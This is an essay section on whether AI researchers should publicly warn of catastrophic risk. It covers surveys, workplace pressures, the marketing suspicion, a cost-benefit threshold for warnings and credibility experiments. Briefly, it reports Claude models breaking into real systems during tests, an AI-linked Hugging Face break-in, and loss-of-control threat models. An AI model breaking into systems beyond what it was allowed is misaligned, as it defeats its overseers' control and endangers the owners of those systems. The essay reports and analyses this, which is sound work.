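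Probability questions can mislead in the other direction, because respondents have to put a number on a danger they may never have thought about. Grace and colleagues invited roughly 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task.

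A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster if such a machine exists, and a 50 per cent chance that it ever will, puts the overall risk from it at 5 per cent. Reporting only the 10 per cent figure would make her estimate look twice as high as it is. This objection is weaker than it was in 2023, now that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

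Dietterich's refusal also raises the possibility of nonresponse bias. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and if sceptics were more likely to decline, the median is too high. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce and measure this bias, but it is hard to learn the opinions of people who didn't answer.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That does not measure fear of extinction, since a researcher might want to slow down to protect jobs. But favouring a slowdown or a stop goes further than the July statement, in which over a thousand employees asked only for the means to slow or stop development.

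These results do not show that most researchers privately agree with the most outspoken ones. Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are at least twice the median in the 2023 survey. The researchers who ran another survey of the field, covered by Tech Brew (2025), complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views, and they counted AI evangelists among those voices.

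Coxon's charge, however, was about senior people at the leading companies, who make up a small part of any survey this broad. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities, which suggests that working for a company does not change the answer much. But "industry" includes thousands of firms that are not trying to build superintelligence. To test Coxon's claim directly, someone would have to survey senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind anonymously, then compare the answers with what the same group tells the press.

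Researchers can also know the arguments and be sincerely calm. The researcher who wrote the personal statement says many of his colleagues accept that the hardest version of the alignment problem is unsolved, but expect better models to help solve it. He thinks they are wrong, because future models may bias the advice they give. Still, a colleague who holds that view and sounds relaxed in an interview is saying what he believes.

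### Reasons to keep quiet

AI researchers at companies face a pressure that Hansen's glaciologists mostly did not, since their employers sell what they would be warning about. Many also own shares in their employer. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and presumably kept theirs. Contracts can also restrict what people say after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit terms to take away departing employees' vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticize the company.

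Some pressures against speaking out are subtler. Participants in the Palisade videos said that AI companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. The Trump administration regards a slowdown as a threat in itself, because it expects China to keep going. Ridicule has also deterred people. Krueger opened his 2023 comment by describing a White House press secretary who could not suppress her laughter at a question about whether AI might kill everyone.

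The strength of these pressures is hard to judge. Hubinger, Wang and their colleague Drake Thomas all wrote while employed at Anthropic, so the company's staff were not completely barred from speaking publicly. Most of the remaining evidence comes from people who did speak, so it can't show how many others kept quiet.

### Is the alarm marketing?

Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. The suspicion is reasonable, because a product that might overpower humanity must be very capable, and investors pay for capability. Anthropic has another motive, because it has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading companies, and that distinction matters more if the technology is dangerous. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

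Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but he still owns shares in OpenAI. Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, but writing this did not require him to give any up. Both men may be entirely sincere, but a company can still profit from its employees' fears.

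Other facts fit the marketing theory less well. In 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the median researcher already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in such documents largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is probably not advertising. Coxon also says executives sound less frightened in the press than they do in private, which is the opposite of what we should expect if the alarm were a sales pitch.

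AI companies have both offered reassurance and issued warnings. Reuters says that executives have tried to allay their employees' concerns. But *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Altman as saying there are two ways AI progress "could go very badly". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed, though Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models that month.

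Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks executives are more frank about the danger than about what their own companies could do about it. He told Reuters that executives who talk about pacing the frontier mean "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerate how much the race is purely a coordination problem. He thinks a company doing something very dangerous should just slow down. He also said it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct".

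## When is a blunt warning justified, and does it cost credibility?

A small chance of an enormous disaster can justify a public warning, as long as the speaker doesn't make the chance sound bigger than she thinks it is. The damage to her credibility is probably modest. In experiments, climate scientists who took a position on policy lost little or no credibility, but recommending limits on coal plants is very different from telling people that AI may kill them.

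### How likely does a disaster have to be?

The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) offered the title of his paper, *Big bang, low bar*, as a slogan for this rule because he thought even expert commentators on AI kept forgetting it. His main example was a 2023 editorial in Nature, which dismissed talk of extinction as "fearmongering narratives" and urged people to discuss AI's present harms. Price replied that leading scientists disagreed about the danger, and that wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore has the heavier burden of proof.

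Price compared the editors with the NASA officials who launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers had warned the day before that cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected, the engineers' own managers overruled the warning, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, while its own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggested a crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million for the risk from AI that might threaten the whole species, which is roughly the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight.

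That figure is a limit on the risk people should accept. To decide when to speak, a researcher also has to consider what a false alarm would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the harm a warning would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the warning if it isn't. On average the warning averts *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worth giving when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

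Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 99 and *C* is 1. The threshold is then 1 per cent, so a researcher who puts the danger at 5 per cent should speak.

*B* includes only the harm that the warning averts, so it is zero if everyone ignores the warning, however many lives are at stake. False alarms reduce *B* by making people less likely to act on later warnings. Suppose that after several false alarms people are half as likely to act, which cuts *B* to 49.5, and that another false alarm would do five times as much harm because it would discredit other warnings too. The threshold rises to 5/54.5, or about 9 per cent. The researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent should now keep quiet, although the danger hasn't changed.

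A low threshold for warning will also produce false alarms. Someone who warns of a hundred unrelated dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening, should expect about 99 of them not to happen. She will have been wrong about 99 times if she said each disaster was coming, but her record will be excellent if she gave each a 1 per cent chance. So she can use the rule to decide when to speak, but it doesn't justify stating a higher probability than she believes.

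Extinction warnings are especially hard to judge by their track record. If people ignored a correct warning, nobody would be left to see that it was right. A warning that led people to prevent the disaster could later look like a false alarm.

### The case for restraint

All this assumes that researchers can usefully estimate *p*. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no well-tested theory to predict it, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as guesses.

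Price had considered a similar objection. He answered that risk managers often have to work with experts' rough judgments, since doing nothing is also a choice. Both points can be right, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what the speaker asks for. A guess of 5 per cent may be too unreliable to justify banning a technology but still justify paying for research into whether it is dangerous. An unreliable estimate also doesn't show that the true risk is low.

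Price also discussed "Pascal's mugging", the worry that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. He replied that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for a researcher who puts the probability at 5 or 10 per cent. But the objection still applies to Price's limit of 1 in 10 million, since hardly anyone could show that a radically new technology was that safe.

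In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) partly defends the norms behind Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though she is much more worried about AI than they are. She compares science to a court that excludes hearsay. Such a court sometimes ignores good evidence, but people with different prejudices can accept its verdicts. These norms also make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, about eighty years before a scientific consensus emerged. Cotra still suspects that if governments relaxed their demand for scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

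She also thinks these norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025 her colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial that suggested AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When they tried to repeat it with newer tools, some participants dropped out or switched tasks because they didn't want to risk working without AI. Cotra wants to speed up the science. She thinks researchers may be able to agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time, though on much weaker evidence than they have for climate change.

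Some security experts prefer to argue from past incidents. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg said the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He declined to predict the future, but said that if the immediate problem is AI agents getting into systems they shouldn't, better security may be the more attainable place to start.

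Sceptics can check a warning based on recorded incidents, but people can still disagree about what an incident means. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and mostly blamed the way it had set up the tests. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. Researchers who will speak only about recorded incidents also can't warn of a disaster so severe that there would be no chance to prevent a second one.

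### Did OpenAI cry wolf over GPT-2?

People who accuse AI companies of raising false alarms often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version, and headlines reported that it was too dangerous to release. Nine months later OpenAI released it anyway, and it is weak by today's standards.

OpenAI had claimed much less than the headlines suggested. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse, but it did not mention extinction. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It then released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

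With GPT-2, OpenAI took a minor, reversible precaution against a moderate harm and dropped it when the harm didn't appear, so the episode is a poor example of a false prophecy of doom. Critics can fairly say that the precaution was unnecessary, or that it was good publicity. But the episode hurts researchers who give warnings today, because many people remember the headline without the caveats. NASA had the same trouble in 1992, when it said only that an Arctic ozone hole could open. Researchers therefore have to think about what people will repeat, as well as what they literally said.

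### The case for plainness

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people worried about AI do more harm by hedging than by speaking plainly. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that if a speaker seems embarrassed to believe AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as embarrassing. He recalls a dinner where he urged guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

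Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped write it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have survived. Soares thought its supporters should have talked openly about extinction and asked for rules to match. He argued that politicians who heard of a terrible danger and then saw a bill that mostly required annual reports would suspect another motive, since "people can often tell when you're being fishy." He admits that the veto was consistent with both views. A tougher bill would also have given its opponents more to attack.

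Nate Soares's better evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five responded with strong praise. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they approached declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. AI had also improved a great deal since the fight over SB 1047 began, and that progress may have done more than plain speaking to make people listen.

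Soares says he uses "courage" to mean the content of a warning, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. His advice is sound for people who share his level of concern, but a researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent would exaggerate by repeating the title of his book. She would be speaking plainly if she said that the chance is about one in twenty and that this is far too high.

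Bagiński and Buteau wrote *Safety researchers should take a public stance* for people who had joined AI companies to make AI safer. They said many of these people privately consider the AI race unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work), and they urged those who do to say so publicly.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the best reply, in the comments under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. The researcher thought a ban had almost no political chance, and that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce its author's influence inside the company. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning the public, and the researcher expected a few dozen employees out of thousands to add little. By this argument, *B* in the threshold is small because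 others have already spoken, and *C* includes the safety work that an insider could no longer do. The researcher also reminded readers that people who stay silent may simply disagree.

Another commenter answered that politicians look to the companies for signs that the danger is real, and that the silence of people inside them is conspicuous. If every insider stays silent because they think the world won't listen, their silence makes it less likely to. This is a good argument against a general rule of silence, but it doesn't show that any particular person should speak.

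The DeepMind researcher also described the constraints on staff. Large companies let employees talk to the media only if they trust them not to produce alarming headlines, and press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. The researcher tried to say only true things and avoided topics where it was impossible to say anything worthwhile. Someone who took a recent interview as the researcher's full opinion might therefore draw some wrong conclusions. The researcher practises reticence in Hansen's sense and thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

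### What happens to scientists who speak out

The communication researcher John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether advocacy damages a scientist's credibility. They invented a meteorologist, Dr David Wilson, and wrote six Facebook posts for him, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (2016). The mildest reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million, and the strongest recommended specific policies. The sample was 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Wilson's credibility hardly changed between posts, though it fell slightly when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in scientists in general hardly changed either.

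The nuclear result suggests that people react more to what a scientist recommends than to whether he recommends anything. Kotcher's team did not test interviews, opinion articles or protests. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

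*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on an even less controversial subject. In the experiment, 996 Dutch adults read an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version a fictional professor gave only the facts, and in the other he also told readers to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers rated the professor slightly more credible when he advocated, mainly because they thought he cared more. But readers who worried less about climate change rated him relatively lower, and his appeal did not make people feel more called to act.

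Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier work showing that scientists lose a lot of credibility when they urge people to save energy while having a large carbon footprint themselves. This finding may matter more for AI. Hubinger could be accused of the same kind of inconsistency because he still works at Anthropic. Coxon is less exposed to that charge. None of these experiments tested a researcher who warns about his own employer's product.

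### Do frightening messages backfire?

In 2011 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire climate messages make some people more sceptical. Their paper, *Apocalypse Soon?*, argues that a looming catastrophe threatens people's belief that the world is just, and that they protect this belief by doubting the catastrophe. In one experiment, students read an article about global warming, and half of them were given a version that ended in dire warnings (Association for Psychological Science, *Global warming warnings can backfire*). The other experiment had only 45 participants. Half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", to strengthen their belief in a just world, before they answered questions about the climate (Scientific American, *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*).

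Feinberg and Willer found that among people who believed strongly in a just world, a dire message increased scepticism if it offered no solution and reduced scepticism if it offered one. If that holds for AI, Hubinger's statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is the kind of message most likely to backfire, however honest it is.

But the evidence is thin. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) conceded in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* that the original studies were too small, and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people. Feinberg and Willer then joined a wider test of well-known climate messages, reported in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). In five replications with 3,216 people, the team found limited evidence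 that three highly cited strategies persuaded people. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

Larger studies suggest that alarm has mixed effects. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* compared 11 approaches among 59,440 people in 63 countries and found that "doom and gloom" messages most increased people's willingness to share climate information. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) puts the increase at 12 per cent, but reports that these messages lowered sceptics' support for climate policy and reduced tree planting. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, researchers told some of their 10,527 participants that scientists agree humans are changing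 the climate, and others that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The second message worked no better than the first.

The best experiments on AI warnings address a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

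Reading about extinction did not consistently lower people's concern about present harms. In the second experiment, it lowered their ratings of the impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. This is good evidence against the claim that readers can worry about only one kind of danger. It is weaker evidence about lawmakers and editors, who have limited time and may well drop one subject for another. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure what people thought of whoever gave the warning.

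These experiments also didn't follow anyone through a warning that failed to come true. We can therefore still only guess how much credibility researchers would lose by raising a false alarm about AI, though the threshold for a blunt warning depends heavily on it.

### Individuals and panels

Experts who would each state a different probability on their own have to agree on wording when they write as a panel, which is why Hansen wanted a plainer Academy study alongside the IPCC's reports. The closest equivalent to the IPCC in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts produce under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of about thirty countries.

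In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and his co-authors described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They reported that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

This wording avoids the worst fault of the IPCC's 2007 range because it gives no figure that leaves out the most dangerous part. But a hurried reader could take "current systems lack the capabilities" as reassurance about the next decade, the period Hubinger was talking about. The text also predates the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which was far from an irreversible loss of control but shows how quickly a panel's description of "current systems" can go out of date.

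Bengio has spoken more bluntly elsewhere. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and thirty governments still backed a report with his name on it.
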